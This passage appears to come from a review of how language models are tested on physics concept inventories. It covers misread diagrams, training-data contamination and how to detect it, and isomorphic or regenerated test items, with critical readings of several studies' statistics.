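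Polverini and Gregorcic (2025), in *Multimodal large language models and physics visual tasks*, tested 14 models on four inventories, chosen because nearly every item requires reading a picture. They ran each of the 102 items ten times per model in mid-2025. OpenAI's o3 scored 76.2 percent, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 75.8, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 57.0, OpenAI's GPT-4o 42.8, and Google's small Gemma 3-4b 21.0. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash both with and without reasoning, the extra text that some models produce to work through a problem before answering. Reasoning raised its score from 62.5 to 66.8 percent.

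Even the best models scored unevenly across topics. For example, o3 scored 88 percent on graphs of motion but 46 percent on geometrical optics. Gemma 3-4b scored 25 percent on the optics test with no variation between runs, getting the same five of the 20 items right each time.

The testing procedure also affects the scores. On an inventory about pictures of quantum states, GPT-4o scored 32 percent in Kortemeyer and colleagues' study and 22 percent in Polverini and Gregorcic's. On an inventory about electricity and magnetism, it scored 66 and 57 percent. Polverini and Gregorcic used a later version of the model and told it to answer N if no option seemed correct, and they counted N as an error. A ten-point difference between two models tested in different studies may therefore mean very little.

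### An inventory that no model had seen

Most of these tests have circulated for years, and the models' training text may contain them. Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues (2026), in *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory*, avoided this problem by using a new test, the Classical Relativity Concept Inventory, which three of them had helped develop at the University of Trento. Its 21 items are about how motion looks to different observers, such as a passenger on an accelerating train. Its developers had used interviews, expert review and statistical checks, and 267 first-year students had taken it in Italian after instruction. The questions and answers had not appeared online when the researchers tested the models, between 20 December 2025 and 10 January 2026.

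They gave screenshots of an English translation to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, and submitted each item 30 times to each model, for 1,890 responses. They prompted each model to describe the picture, work through the physics, and then choose a letter. The researchers wanted all three models to have the same temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. OpenAI lets users set the temperature only when reasoning is off, so the main GPT-5.2 runs didn't use reasoning, while both Gemini models reasoned by default.

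Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97 percent, Gemini 3 Pro 89 percent, and GPT-5.2 73 percent. GPT-5.2 reached 85 to 86 percent with reasoning on, so its reasoning setting accounted for much of the gap between it and the Gemini models. The students averaged 62 percent.

To find out what went wrong, the researchers judged every response on three points: whether it described the picture correctly, whether it applied the physics correctly to the scene it described, and whether the chosen letter followed from its argument. Two people independently judged 180 responses and agreed on 538 of 540 decisions. One person then judged the rest. The table lists the six items on which GPT-5.2 did worst without reasoning, with its share of right answers at three settings.

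| Item | No reasoning | Medium reasoning | High reasoning | Main error without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4: speed of a drone as seen from a boat | 0% | near 0% | near 0% | picture |
| Q16: water in a container on a rough slope | 3% | low | low | picture |
| Q15: water in a container on a smooth slope | 7% | 60% | 90% | picture |
| Q20 | 10% | 63% | 50% | picture |
| Q21: orbital motion | 43% | 97% | 93% | physics |
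| Q17: pendulum in free fall | 60% | 100% | 100% | physics, then choice of letter |

About 84 percent of the students answered Q4 correctly, yet GPT-5.2 chose the same wrong option in all 30 runs. The drone flies at right angles to the boat's course, but the drawing is in perspective, and GPT-5.2 described the drone as flying partly in the boat's direction. If the drone has speed d, the boat has speed b, and θ is the angle between their directions, the drone's speed relative to the boat is

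√(d² + b² − 2db cos θ)

At 90 degrees the last term vanishes, and the result is greater than d for any values of b and d. At a smaller angle it is greater than d only if b > 2d cos θ, so the answer depends on the speeds. GPT-5.2 chose "can't tell", which is the right answer for the scene it had described.

Q17 is a clearer case of missing physics. In a falling laboratory, a pendulum's rigid rod keeps the bob moving in a circle. In 12 of 30 responses, GPT-5.2 described the picture correctly but argued that the bob would stop circling and move in a straight line. It then chose a parabola as the closest option. With reasoning on, it answered correctly every time.

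Tufino and colleagues conclude that reasoning removes physics errors but can't make up for misread pictures. Q4 and Q16 fit this. Q15 fits less well, because most of the errors there were also in describing the picture, yet reasoning raised the share of right answers from 7 to 90 percent. So a wrong description doesn't prove that the model can't read the drawing.

A poor translation caused most of GPT-5.2's errors on another item, Q1, which asks about a body's acceleration in a frame of reference fixed to the body itself, where the acceleration must be zero. The English version called this frame "comoving", and GPT-5.2 without reasoning was right in one of 30 runs (3 percent). When the researchers replaced the word with "attached", it was right in 80 percent. In special relativity, a comoving frame can mean one that matches the body's velocity only for an instant, and the body may well accelerate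 in such a frame. GPT-5.2 often took the word in this sense. In the 20 percent of runs it still got wrong with the new wording, it did confuse acceleration in the attached frame with acceleration as an outside observer would measure it. Both Gemini models were right every time with either word, and Tufino and colleagues report in their preprint that 87 percent of the students answered the Italian version correctly. The reported average of 73 percent uses the new wording and would have been about 70 percent with the old.

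Some right answers were doubtful because the responses misread the picture or got the physics wrong. On Q15, 23 of Gemini 3 Flash's 30 responses described the picture incorrectly, but all 30 gave the right answer because the mistake concerned one of the wrong options. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.2 answered Q16 correctly only once. Its explanation had the water's surface steeper than the slope, which is physically impossible, and it reached the correct option only because it also misread the picture.

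Because the inventory was unpublished, Gemini 3 Flash could not have remembered the answer key, so its 97 percent score reflects real competence on these 21 items as Tufino and colleagues presented them. The score does not show how the model got the answers right. Template matching could have produced many of them, because the physics is standard textbook material and the training text must contain many problems about trains, lifts and falling objects.

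GPT-5.2 without reasoning made at least one mistake on 11 items. On four of them, its most common wrong answer was also the students', but it answered each of those four correctly more than three-quarters of the time. On the five items that it missed in most runs, its most common wrong answer always differed from the students'. This is the pattern to expect if students go wrong because of misconceptions and the model because it misreads pictures. However, the students worked in Italian and the model in English, and a single inventory provides few items for comparison.

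Tufino and colleagues also measured how widely the answers to each item were spread, using Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of answers that went to each option, and H is zero if every answer is the same. On Q4, GPT-5.2 had an entropy of 0. Gemini 3 Pro's answers were split 40, 40 and 20 percent among three options, which gives 1.52. Across the 21 items, all three models had significantly lower entropy than the students. The researchers see this as a sign that models and students make errors differently, but the comparison only weakly supports this. Entropy is also low when nearly all answers are correct, and the models were correct more often. Also, 30 runs of one model are more like one student answering 30 times than like 267 students each answering once.

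### Misread diagrams and missing physics

The same weakness with pictures appears outside concept inventories. In *Assessing AI in Introductory Physics Problem Solving*, Bralin and Rebello (2026) tested o4-mini, a 2025 OpenAI model, on 1,203 problems from a standard textbook. It solved 96 percent of the text-only problems and 79 percent of those with images. In the chapter on motion along a straight line, it solved all 25 text-only problems in every run but scored only 46 percent on the ten with images. The two sets contain different problems, though, so the ones with images may be harder for other reasons.

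*SeePhys Pro* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removed this doubt by presenting the same physics in four versions of each of 1,000 problems. The first version is entirely in words. The second moves the structure of the system, such as the connections of a circuit, into a drawing. The third also moves the labels and values into the drawing, and the fourth turns the whole problem into a single image with handwritten text. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The row for GPT-5.4 is based on 800 of the problems and the other rows on the remaining 200.

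| | Words only | Structure in drawing | Labels and values too | All in one image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67.4 | 64.1 | 55.8 | 53.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 74.0 | 67.0 | 56.5 | 46.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.0 | 72.0 | 66.5 | 66.5 |
| 100 Chinese high-school students | 54.0 | 58.5 | 59.5 | 56.0 |

The students did slightly better with drawings than without, so the drawings evidently contain the information a person needs. The models' scores usually dropped most with the third version. The models could often follow the structure of a drawing but then misread a value or attached it to the wrong part.

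Xiang and colleagues also point out that, of the problems GPT-5.4 solved in words, it solved only 65 percent in the last version. This overstates the effect of the change in form, because a model may miss a problem on a second attempt even if nothing has changed. Their figures imply that GPT-5.4 failed about 190 problems in the last version that it had solved in words, but solved about 75 that it had missed in words. If the form made no difference, the two numbers would be roughly equal. The difference of 115 problems out of 800, or 14 percentage points, is a better measure of how much the pictures lowered GPT-5.4's score.

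Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and credit a model with reading a picture it never used. In a separate experiment, Xiang and colleagues trained models on physics problems with every image masked, and the models still became more accurate on other problems with visible images. Further checks suggested that the models had learned to use clues in the wording and regularities in the collection of problems.

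The more recent models in these studies were generally better at reading diagrams. In *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education*, Donaldson, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) tested models in late 2025 on 15 problems that require a diagram, most of them new. Human markers gave Gemini 3 Pro full marks in mechanics and electromagnetism and 96 percent in quantum physics, and GPT-5.1 got 94 to 96 percent across the three subjects. Donaldson and colleagues conclude that diagrams are no longer a fundamental barrier. That conclusion seems too strong to draw from 15 problems, since Gemini 3 Pro got the drone question right in only 40 percent of runs a few weeks later. But OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have released newer models than any tested in these studies, and a current model might read the drone drawing without difficulty. Google withdrew the tested version of Gemini 3 Pro in March 2026, before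 the results from Trento appeared in print.

Misreading a diagram can involve template matching, as one of the 15 problems shows. In its diagram, a horizontal force acts on an object on a slope. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes treated the force as parallel to the slope, as it is in many textbook problems, and so derived the wrong result. Donaldson and colleagues think that when a model fails to extract something from a diagram, it falls back on the most familiar arrangement. If a model still made this mistake when the text stated that the force is horizontal, it would be solving the familiar problem instead of the one it was given.

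## How training data contaminates a concept test

A problem is familiar to a model when something like it appeared in the training text. *Contamination* means that the training text contains test items, or material close enough to them to raise the score. Training text can help a model with the trolley item in at least four ways, though people usually think of a leaked answer key.

| What the training text contains | Example | The same thing for a student |
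|---|---|---|
| The item with its key | The trolley question, followed by "C" | Cheating |
| A paraphrase or translation | A lorry rolls into a parked car; which pushes harder? | Coaching for the test |
| A discussion of the item or its misconception | A teacher explains online why so many students choose A | Good teaching, unless it gives away the item |
| Many problems of the same type | Chapters of exercises on collisions | Ordinary study |

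Song, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, also count as contamination fragments of solutions and text written by other models, which may contain unintended variants of a question.

A student who works through 40 collision problems before answering the trolley item will remember few of them in detail, and the item will differ from most of them, so a right answer suggests that the student has learned something more general. A model's training text may include many thousands of collision problems. Almost any new item will then closely resemble one of them, and the model can answer from a template that no student has seen enough problems to build. Practice therefore raises w, the chance of passing without understanding, much more for a model than for a student. If the training text includes the answer key, w may be as high as u, the chance of passing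 with understanding, in which case a pass doesn't change the odds that the model understands. The model may still have the concept, since students also acquire it through practice.

### Duplicates in different words

Companies rarely publish their training text, so outsiders usually can't check what a model was trained on. Olmo 3's training data is public, and Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues searched it for *semantic duplicates* in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026). A semantic duplicate is a training example that is worded differently from a test item, but a model that learns to solve it can also solve the test item. The question about the lorry is a semantic duplicate of the trolley item.

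They searched all the data from the later stages of Olmo 3's training and a random 1 percent of the text from the first stage, about 260 gigabytes in total. A separate network turned each piece of text into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar content get vectors pointing in similar directions. The similarity of two vectors a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

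cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

For each test problem, the researchers took 100 matches from the most similar 0.1 percent of each dataset. They used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to check whether each match was a duplicate, then used the larger Gemini 3 Pro to recheck the matches Flash had flagged.

Every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76 percent of the problems from CodeForces, a site for programming competitions. Easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have one. This suggests that concept inventory questions are also prone to duplication, because they are elementary and deal with standard situations. The search found no duplicates for MuSR, a set of long stories that call for reasoning, such as murder mysteries. But Olmo 3's training data contained at least 49.5 percent of ZebraLogic, a test made up of logic puzzles, word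 for word. Olmo's developers have since corrected this.

Spiesberger and colleagues regard their rates as minimums because they searched only part of the data and the judge missed some duplicates. But false alarms inflate the rates. If a judge wrongly accepted 1.4 percent of the 100 matches for each problem, it would report a duplicate for 1 − 0.986¹⁰⁰, or 76 percent, of problems even if none existed. When the researchers checked 190 pairs by hand, they found that Gemini 3 Flash had accepted up to 5.5 percent of the non-duplicates. The second check presumably removed many of these errors, but the CodeForces figure could still be too high. The MBPP figure is more reliable because about 40 percent of its matches were duplicates, far more than false alarms could explain.

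Developers try to remove test items from training text, but mostly by searching for shared strings. One standard filter flags text that shares 13 consecutive words with a test item, and another flags text that shares 50 characters. Neither filter would catch the lorry example. When Spiesberger and colleagues applied such filters to the duplicates they found, no single method removed more than 6.5 percent. All the methods together removed 11 percent of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6 percent of the MBPP duplicates.

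### What training on duplicates does to scores

To test whether duplicates raise scores, the researchers split three of the benchmarks in half. They trained Olmo 3 further on exact copies or semantic duplicates of one half (the seen items), then tested it on the original items from both halves. They also tested it on a related control benchmark to see whether the training had improved a broader skill. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with one kind of semantic duplicate for each benchmark.

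| Benchmark | Training material | Before | Seen half | Unseen half | Control, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | exact copies | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 28.3, 27.7 |
| MuSR | semantic duplicates | 66.0 | 87.5 | 87.9 | 28.3, 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic | exact copies | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 50.1, 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic | paraphrases | 36.9 | 39.2 | 36.2 | 50.1, 49.3 |
| MBPP | exact copies | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.3, 49.2 |
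| MBPP | semantic duplicates | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 55.3, 67.0 |

Training on semantic duplicates raised Olmo 3's score on MuSR by as much as 22 points. The gain was just as large on stories whose duplicates the model had not trained on, so remembered answers can't explain it. Olmo 3 had learned something about MuSR stories in general, but its score on the control stayed flat. Spiesberger and colleagues call this *shallow generalization*, meaning better performance on one benchmark but not on related ones.

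The evidence that the gain is shallow is weaker than the evidence for the gain itself, as the researchers partly acknowledge. The control for MuSR was a set of detective stories so hard that Olmo 3 scored 28 percent, compared with 24 percent for guessing. The model could have become noticeably better at reasoning about stories and still failed most of these. The control for ZebraLogic consisted of science questions, which have little to do with logic puzzles. Only MBPP had a close match, another set of Python problems, and there semantic duplicates raised the control score by 12 points. The model also trained on worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, so it may have learned a better way of working through a story as well as the type of story. On ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates barely helped, and one heavily altered version lowered the score to 28 percent.

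The researchers also estimated the effect at a realistic dose. If 40 percent of the closest 0.1 percent of examples are duplicates of a given item, as on MBPP, the rate is

0.40 × 0.001 = 0.0004, or 4 in 10,000

Researchers added four duplicates of each of 125 MuSR items to a training set of 10,000 examples. After ten passes through this set, Olmo 3 and two models from Alibaba's Qwen family scored 10 to 11 points higher on unseen MuSR items than the same models trained on clean data. Part of Olmo 3's gap arose because the clean model's score fell from 57 to 51 percent during the last five passes. This much duplication is realistic only for a benchmark as common in training data as MBPP. Olmo 3's original training data contained no duplicates of MuSR items.

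None of the four benchmarks is a concept inventory, so this study does not measure how many duplicates of Force Concept Inventory (FCI) questions are in the training data or how many points they add to a model's score. Olmo 3's training data is public, so researchers could run the same search for the FCI's 30 questions.

In *Translating the Force Concept Inventory in the age of AI*, Babayeva, Dunlap and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o translate the FCI into 53 languages and then answer it in each. On the 19 questions that don't require a picture, it gave only 18 wrong answers out of 1,007. Translating a test therefore doesn't protect against contamination, because whatever GPT-4o uses to answer the English questions also works in other languages.

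Some translations changed the physics in the questions. In one question, "arithmetic sum" became "vector sum" in several languages, which made a different option correct, and GPT-4o chose that option. In a Somali version of another question, a force changed direction, and GPT-4o gave the right answer for the new direction. A model that had memorised the answer key would have given the original answers. Babayeva and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o was not simply relying on memorised content. These cases support that conclusion, but there are few of them, and the altered questions may resemble other textbook problems.

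GPT-4o introduced a third change when it translated a question about a box on a floor from Somali back into English. It made the floor "smooth", which in physics problems usually means frictionless, and the question no longer made sense. Babayeva and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o added the word because smooth floors were so common in its training data. If so, training on ordinary practice material can also lower a score.

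### Looking for traces in the model

Without the training text, researchers can look for signs of a test in the model itself. The simplest sign is the loss, which for a text of T tokens is

loss = −(1/T) × (sum of log p over the tokens)

where p is the probability the model gave each token in view of those before it. Predictable text has a low loss, and text from the training data tends to be more predictable. Other methods look only at the least probable tokens, compare the loss with that of a reference model, or check whether repeated answers to a question are suspiciously alike.

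In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten methods for detecting contamination. They deliberately contaminated each model by training it on half the questions from six benchmarks, then measured how well each method distinguished those questions from the other half. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a method rates a random seen question as more likely to have been in the training data than a random unseen one, so a score of 50 percent is no better than guessing.

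In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a small Qwen model on the leaked questions and a stronger model's worked answers. The best method for detecting this contamination, which uses a reference model, scored 89 percent, and the plain loss scored 75. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning, which developers commonly use to build reasoning models by rewarding right answers. The scores fell to 80 and 61 percent, and with more steps the loss became almost useless for detection. The model still benefited from the contamination, averaging 45.6 percent on the benchmarks, against 40.5 for a model that went through the same two stages without the leaked questions.

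Wang and colleagues attribute the fading signal to clipping, a widely used rule that limits how much a single training step can change the probability of a token. According to their analysis, clipping lets the model's confidence on unseen questions catch up with its confidence on seen ones. Without clipping, the loss method's AUROC fell by only 2 points instead of 14.

Detection was even less accurate when contamination was the last stage of training. The researchers took four finished reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and trained them on half the questions with worked reasoning. One model's average score rose from 48 to 60 percent, yet across all ten methods and four models the average AUROC was between 46 and 66 percent. The models' confidence had risen about equally on both halves. The methods rely on a gap between seen and unseen questions, and a model that has learned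 the whole type of question shows little or no gap. A negative result from such a method is therefore not evidence that a reasoning model's score is free of contamination.

Song and colleagues propose a different check. Several copies of a model each delete parts of a question, reword it and add noise, and another copy answers from the combined result. If that copy does better than it does with a faithful version of the question, they suspect that the scattered clues helped it recall the test. They found such gains in several models on 100 questions from one benchmark. But the faithful version came from only one copy, while the noisy input could combine versions from several, so the gains may have come from reading more than one version of the question. A fair comparison would also combine several faithful versions.

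### Secret, recent and regenerated items

Since detection is unreliable, test makers try to prevent contamination. They can keep items secret, write them after a model's training data ends, or generate fresh versions for every test. The table compares how well each method protects against the four kinds of exposure.

| Exposure | Secret items | Items written after training | Regenerated items |
|---|---|---|---|
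| Item with its key | yes, until it leaks | yes, for that model | yes |
| Paraphrase or translation | only of the item itself | only of the item itself | partly |
| Discussion of the item or its misconception | of the item only | of the item only | no |
| Many problems of the same type | no | no | no |

Test items are hard to keep secret, because testing a company's chatbot on an item sends the text to that company. Secrecy also prevents other researchers from checking the quality of the items. If a test is written after the training data ends, like the unpublished relativity inventory, its makers can publish it after using it so that others can check it, but then it is of little use for testing the next generation of models. Mathematicians took this approach in February 2026 with First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems. Entrants had one week to solve them, according to Quanta Magazine's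 *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

A new item can still duplicate an old one, because a concept test has to cover the standard concepts of its subject. Writing an item after a model's training data was collected is therefore weaker evidence that the model hasn't seen the question when the item tests elementary physics than when it is a research problem.

Regenerating test items prevents a model from memorising all of them. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend drawing items at random from a growing pool, but in their own MuSR experiment, training on duplicates of half the stories improved performance just as much on the other half. If a program produces a thousand versions of the trolley item by changing names and numbers, a model can learn the pattern from a few of them. Wang and colleagues also call minor changes to existing benchmarks "definitely inadequate". Making larger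 changes without altering the concept is a separate problem.

Spiesberger and colleagues also suggest reporting each score beside the model's score on a control benchmark from the same field, where the model already performs well above chance. A rise in the main score without a rise in the control would suggest that the model has learned the test rather than the subject, though this comparison doesn't remove contamination.

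### Problems that nobody had solved

Open research problems offer the strongest protection against contamination, because their answers aren't in the training text or anywhere else. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published an unreleased model's results on 372 open problems in mathematics. One result was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot posed.

The conjecture is about networks of points that have to be coloured. Each link between two points has a rule under which any colour at one end allows exactly one colour at the other. If some colouring satisfies every rule, a computer can find it quickly, because the colour of one point settles the colours of its neighbours, then of their neighbours, and so on. The conjecture is that when even a few rules have to fail, and there are enough colours, it is extremely hard (NP-hard) to tell a network in which 99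 percent of the rules can hold from one in which no colouring satisfies more than 1 percent.

In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) reports that the proof comes with a certificate in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Almost no human had yet understood any of the new proofs. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper horribly written. She found its central construction, a way of encoding information, "completely new" and unlike the codes specialists normally use.

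This success rules out several explanations that remain open for the trolley item. The model can't have recalled the proof, since none existed. It also couldn't have taken the proof from the related result that a team at MIT published shortly before. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that the team rushed to publish because of rumours of OpenAI's proof. The model can't have succeeded by luck either, because guessing doesn't produce a long proof that passes a computer check. The training text did contain decades of partial results and techniques, as a mathematician's education does. But using those to build a new argument is more than matching a problem to a familiar one, so language models can do more than return or lightly alter solutions they have seen.

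The proof is still one success among many attempts. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and that 63 percent of the 372 results are full solutions, so the model fully solved about 6 percent of the problems. One proof is enough to show that a model can do such work, whatever the number of failures. But the failures matter for measuring reliability, and a concept test measures reliability across many small changes.

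If a person had written a proof like this, it would also show that they had elementary knowledge, because people learn the basics before they reach research mathematics. A model may acquire abilities in a different order. The models in the inventory studies could explain the physics of a situation well and still misread a simple drawing of it. The model that produced the proof would very probably do well on the FCI's worded questions, since GPT-4o already answered nearly all of them correctly, but contamination makes a high score on those questions hard to interpret.

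An open problem also lacks the main difficulty of a concept test, which is resisting a familiar answer that a small change to the question has made wrong. It has no familiar answer, so the model has to work one out. A proof of the Unique Games Conjecture therefore provides no evidence about whether a model would still give the familiar answer to an elementary question after such a change.

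## Same concept, new wording and setting

Replacing the trolleys with a ferry and a rowing boat changes the objects in the question but not the answer. Items are *isomorphic* when they differ in wording or objects but the same principle decides the answer in the same way. Giving a model several isomorphic items shows how much its right answers depend on familiar wording and objects.

### Two rewrites of the trolley item

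The trolley item could become either of these:

> An adult on skates glides across level ice and bumps into a small child on skates who is standing still. While the two are touching, how does the force of the adult on the child compare with the force of the child on the adult?

> A full sack of flour slides along a shop counter and knocks into an empty biscuit tin. Compare the push of the tin on the sack with the push of the sack on the tin during the knock.

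The skating version changes the objects but keeps the sentence pattern. The flour version also changes the wording, names the forces in the opposite order and adds friction, which doesn't affect the answer. In both, a heavy moving body hits a light one at rest, so the same wrong ideas are tempting. The options can express the same five ideas in a new order, so that remembering the letter of the original answer doesn't help.

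Small mistakes can spoil a rewritten item. If the child glides into the adult, or the adult pushes the child along at constant speed, the forces are still equal, but the same students are no longer drawn to the wrong answer in the same way. If the question is who gets the harder knock, a reader may think it means who moves away faster, which is the child.

The rewrites should also be about as long and as hard to read as the original, and they shouldn't add a picture, because a model might misread it.

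Both rewrites would catch a model that calls the forces equal only if the bodies have the same name. A model that answers "equal" to every question about a collision would pass both, along with any other rewrite about a collision. An item about two magnets pushing each other apart would catch that model, but not one that answers "equal" whenever two bodies act on each other. Isomorphic items share the same right answer, so exposing a habit of giving that answer too often requires items with a different right answer.

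### Students are swayed by surface too

The psychologists Herbert Simon and John Hayes called two puzzles isomorphic if each step in solving one corresponds to a step in solving the other. Physics education researchers use a looser definition because people solve the same physics problem in different ways. The physicist Chandralekha Singh requires only that both problems involve the same physics principle. Singh's *Assessing Student Expertise in Introductory Physics with Isomorphic Problems, Part I* (2016) cites two classic studies in which beginners sorted mechanics problems by the objects in them, while experts sorted them by principle. Two problems that involve the same principle may therefore look quite different to a student.

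Singh (2016), in *Assessing Student Expertise in Introductory Physics with Isomorphic Problems, Part II*, tested this in nine university courses. Some students answered one problem of a pair, and others answered both, one straight after the other. In one pair, a car is at rest on a slope. A cable holds it in one problem, and friction holds it in the other. The car doesn't move, so the force along the slope must balance the part of the car's weight that pulls it downhill:

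holding force = mg sin θ

Here m is the car's mass, g the acceleration due to gravity and θ the angle of the slope. The answer is the same for the cable and for friction. Yet about 40 percent of students answered the friction problem with μN, the coefficient of static friction times the normal force. μN is the largest friction the surface can supply, not the amount that acts here. Students who had just answered the cable problem did no better. In interviews, students said that friction has its own formula, so the two problems need different methods. Only some became concerned when the interviewer pointed out that all the other forces were the same.

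These students had just taken a course on the subject, but they were still matching templates. They saw the word "friction" and used the formula they associated with it. Other pairs of questions did help. Students did better on a question about a collapsing star when it was paired with one about a spinning skater, because in both cases angular momentum stays the same while the spin speeds up.

A model that solves the cable problem and fails the friction problem is therefore making a common student mistake. Singh put the problems side by side to see whether one would help with the other. To compare models with people, researchers should instead give a model each item in a separate conversation, so that its answer to one can't serve as a hint for the next.

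### Are the rewrites equally hard?

If a model does worse on a rewritten problem, the new version may be harder. Liu, Murch and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Generation and Validation of Isomorphic Physics Problems with GenAI*, used student answers to check for this. They had a language model write 29 banks of isomorphic physics problems, with 10 to 48 problems in each, and a physics teacher reviewed every bank. One bank includes a problem about a traveller dragging a backpack across asphalt and another about a dog pulling a sled over ice. A program chose the numbers within limits that kept every version physically possible.

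More than 220 students then took three exams, with each question drawn at random from one of 20 banks. For each bank, the researchers used a version of Fisher's exact test to check whether its problems differed in difficulty by more than chance would explain. They found no significant difference in 15 of the 20 banks.

This is weaker evidence of equal difficulty than it sounds, because each problem had only 5 to 20 answers. One bank on Newton's third law shows the difficulty. About 240 students answered its 23 problems, roughly ten students per problem, and 84 percent of the answers were right. If all the problems were equally hard, chance alone would spread their scores with a standard deviation of about

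√(0.84 × 0.16 / 10.4) = 0.11, or 11 percentage points

The observed figure was also 11 points. True differences with a standard deviation of 10 points would have raised it only to about 15, which is hard to distinguish from 11 with so few answers. The students could also practise on the banks for one to three weeks before each exam, which may have reduced some differences.

Liu and colleagues also gave 20 banks to 17 small and medium-sized language models to see whether the models could find uneven banks before students did. Students' answers showed significant differences in three of the 13 banks that had student data. The models' answers identified two of those three, and two others that the student data did not confirm. Within banks, the correlation between the models' scores and the students' ranged from −0.37 to 0.54. Models are a poor substitute for students in judging difficulty, but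 their mistakes can reveal a faulty item.

In one problem, a 250 kg boat moves at 3 metres per second, coasts 5 metres through water with a drag of 150 newtons, and then stretches an elastic net by 2 metres before stopping. The question asks for the stiffness k of the net. The water goes on slowing the boat while the net stretches, so the energy balance is

½ × 250 × 3² = 150 × (5 + 2) + ½ × k × 2²

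which gives k = 37.5 newtons per metre. A model that the researchers examined left out the drag during the last 2 metres, which would give 187.5. The new setting had added a step that depends on picturing the scene, and students found this problem unusually hard too. Another problem, about a stunt performer landing on a mat, did not make clear where the height of the fall was measured from. The model misread it, and students asked about the same point during the exam.

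Wu and Ismaili (2026), in *Reliable isomorphic physics problem generation with large language models*, measured how often such faults occur. Their program, built on OpenAI's models, rewrote 13 multiple-choice questions from a mechanics course. Its 19 successful runs produced 247 new questions, and the two researchers judged each one. The table shows part of their results.

| The new question... | All | Conceptual questions |
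|---|---|---|
| tests the same physics | 95% | 100% |
| keeps the logic of the wrong options | 59% | 68% |
| contains no physics errors | 94% | 80% |
| is solvable as written | 89% | 76% |

The conceptual questions, which are closest to inventory items, were the least likely to be solvable. If 24 percent of the rewrites have no clear answer, a model's score could drop by up to 24 points on them even if it understands all the physics. The 24 percent figure comes from only four original questions and one generator, so others may do better or worse.

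A rewritten question can also lose the logic behind the original's wrong options, which is harder to notice. One original question asked for a distance and offered the x- and y-components as wrong options, to catch students who confuse a component of a vector with its length. In a rewrite, the point was 4 units along one axis and 7 along the other, so the distance was √(4² + 7²) = √65, or about 8.06. The program offered 11, 8, 7 and "none of the above", leaving out the other component, 4. It marked "none of the above" as correct because 8.06 is not exactly 8, but most people would choose 8. Test makers who want to compare wrong answers across versions have to check every wrong option by hand.

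### Rewritten inventory questions

In January 2023, soon after ChatGPT came out, Kortemeyer gave it the FCI for *Could an Artificial-Intelligence agent pass an introductory physics course?* (2023), and it got 18 of the 30 questions right. He suspected that the test was in its training data, so he changed the scenario and the order of the options in the last question. ChatGPT still answered correctly, and he concluded that these surface features made no difference.

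One item can't support much of a conclusion, because a chatbot that gets 60 percent of such questions right should get an unrelated one right about 60 percent of the time. The result is evidence against the chatbot having simply memorised the letter of the correct answer to this question, since the letters had changed.

Reid and Galloway extended the idea to five FCI questions (numbers 1, 13, 25, 29 and 30). They picked questions that don't depend on a neighbouring question and need no diagram, so the results don't mix physics with picture reading as scores on the full inventory do. They wrote a new version of each question with the same physics in a different context, and put each question to the models ten times.

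But with five items, a single awkward rewrite that a model always misses lowers its average by 20 points, no matter how many times the researchers repeat the question. Reid and Galloway concluded that newer models generally do better and are almost flawless on basic introductory physics. They also found that a model sometimes reported 99 percent confidence on a question it never got right. A model's stated confidence therefore can't be used to predict which questions it would still answer correctly after a rewrite.

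A convincing version of this experiment would need far more questions, several rewrites of each, and students to answer all of them. Mathematics tests come closer to that scale because a program can change a problem and calculate the new answer.

### Rewritten mathematics problems

In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues built a test called GSM-Symbolic by turning 100 school word problems into templates and generating new versions with different names and numbers. They also added clauses that seemed relevant but didn't affect the answer. Golsefid (2026) reports in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* that one such clause lowered accuracy by up to 65 percent. Many people took the results as evidence that language models match patterns and do not reason, but the models tested are now old.

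Golsefid had a language model reword the same 100 problems, add irrelevant sentences or insert conflicting instructions, such as an order to ignore part of the problem. Automatic checks rejected versions that seemed to change the meaning. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four models, with more weight on versions that differ more from the original text.

| Model | Original | Reworded | Irrelevant sentences | Conflicting instructions |
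|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 98.0 | 96.5 | 96.6 | 87.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.3 | 91.7 | 94.7 | 74.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.3 | 86.7 | 68.3 | 69.2 |
| Phi-4-mini | 72.3 | 68.5 | 72.9 | 56.1 |

Rewording lowered each model's score by less than 4 points, and a few faulty rewrites that passed the checks could account for some of that drop. Irrelevant sentences greatly lowered only GPT-4o mini's score. The conflicting instructions lowered every model's score, but they test which instructions a model follows more than whether it can do the arithmetic.

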